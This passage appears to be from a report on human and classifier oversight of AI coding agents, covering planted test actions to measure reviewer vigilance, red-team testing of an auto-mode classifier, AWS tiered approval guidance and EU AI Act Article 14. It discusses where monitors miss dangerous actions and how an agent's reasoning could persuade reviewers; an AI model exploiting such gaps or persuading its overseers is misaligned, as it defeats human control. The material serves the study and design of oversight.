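- Hsu and colleagues would periodically insert wrong but harmless actions into the approval stream and intercept them before they run. A bank could describe its agent as subject to human approval only if the logs show reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting what the agent proposes. If they approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous, whatever its settings.
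- *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar tests along with a limit on each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.
- *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that AI companies should measure how reliably the whole arrangement catches problems, including the people who are supposed to notice what the software misses.

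Companies already test the software this way. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones Anthropic's auto mode would miss. Anthropic reports that its changes to the classifier then lowered the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic has published nothing comparable about people approving commands in their own work.

If a gate requires approval from both a classifier and a person, the most useful test requests are dangerous ones that the classifier allows, because the person's answer can't change the outcome when the classifier blocks a request. Testing with plainly dangerous commands would overestimate how well people catch the ones the classifier misses. Anthropic's testers stopped commands that the classifier blocked at nearly three times the rate of those it allowed.

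A company also needs a fair number of tests. If a reviewer catches 25 out of 50, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Pooling results across a team gives a more precise average but hides the people who approve everything.

One test in every 200 prompts would make prompts that look dangerous more than 20 times as common as they are behind a strict classifier. Reviewers might then be more careful than without the tests, so the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue, which is a reason to run them permanently. But the tests take time, and reviewers may assume a real attack is another test and refuse the request without reporting it.

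### Guidance from Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends running automated checks before human review. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into three groups. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk ones run while the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones need explicit human approval. Automated checks first remove anything that violates a policy, so that people see only "the genuinely ambiguous cases". If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

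This is mostly sensible. Software enforces the groups before an action can run, and the person can't release anything the policy filter has removed. But the guidance treats the filter only as a way to save reviewers' time and doesn't discuss whether people will check less carefully behind it. It also recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning. Anthropic hides that reasoning from its classifier so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision, and people may be just as easy to persuade. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* partly addresses this by showing the software's own warning above the agent's description. It also describes a stricter option in which people can approve with one tap only if the software has raised no warning, and can refuse requests from a locked phone but not approve them. That makes risky approvals slower, though people can still approve actions with one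 tap when the software has wrongly cleared them.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. The figures for the careful reviewer only partly support this. Working alone, that reviewer lets through 4.7 of the 20 dangerous actions, compared with 2.2 for the classifier alone and 1.1 for the two together. But a user who follows the advice by switching to Manual mode or writing an ask rule replaces the classifier's check with their own instead of combining the two. Keeping both would be better for the most dangerous actions.

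### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also addresses people's reliance on machines, though not the order of checks. The AI Act's current rules on human oversight, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, apply to "high-risk" systems. This category covers safety components of certain products and a list of sensitive uses, so most coding agents probably fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

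Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. The medical students in the prescribing experiment knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, but knowing this did little to protect them. A company could satisfy the wording by holding a training session, without changing the approval screen.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The machine step comes first, followed by two human approvals. "Separately" suggests that each person should do their own check, but the article doesn't specify whether the second may see the first's conclusion. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

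These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was delays in writing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that update, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.
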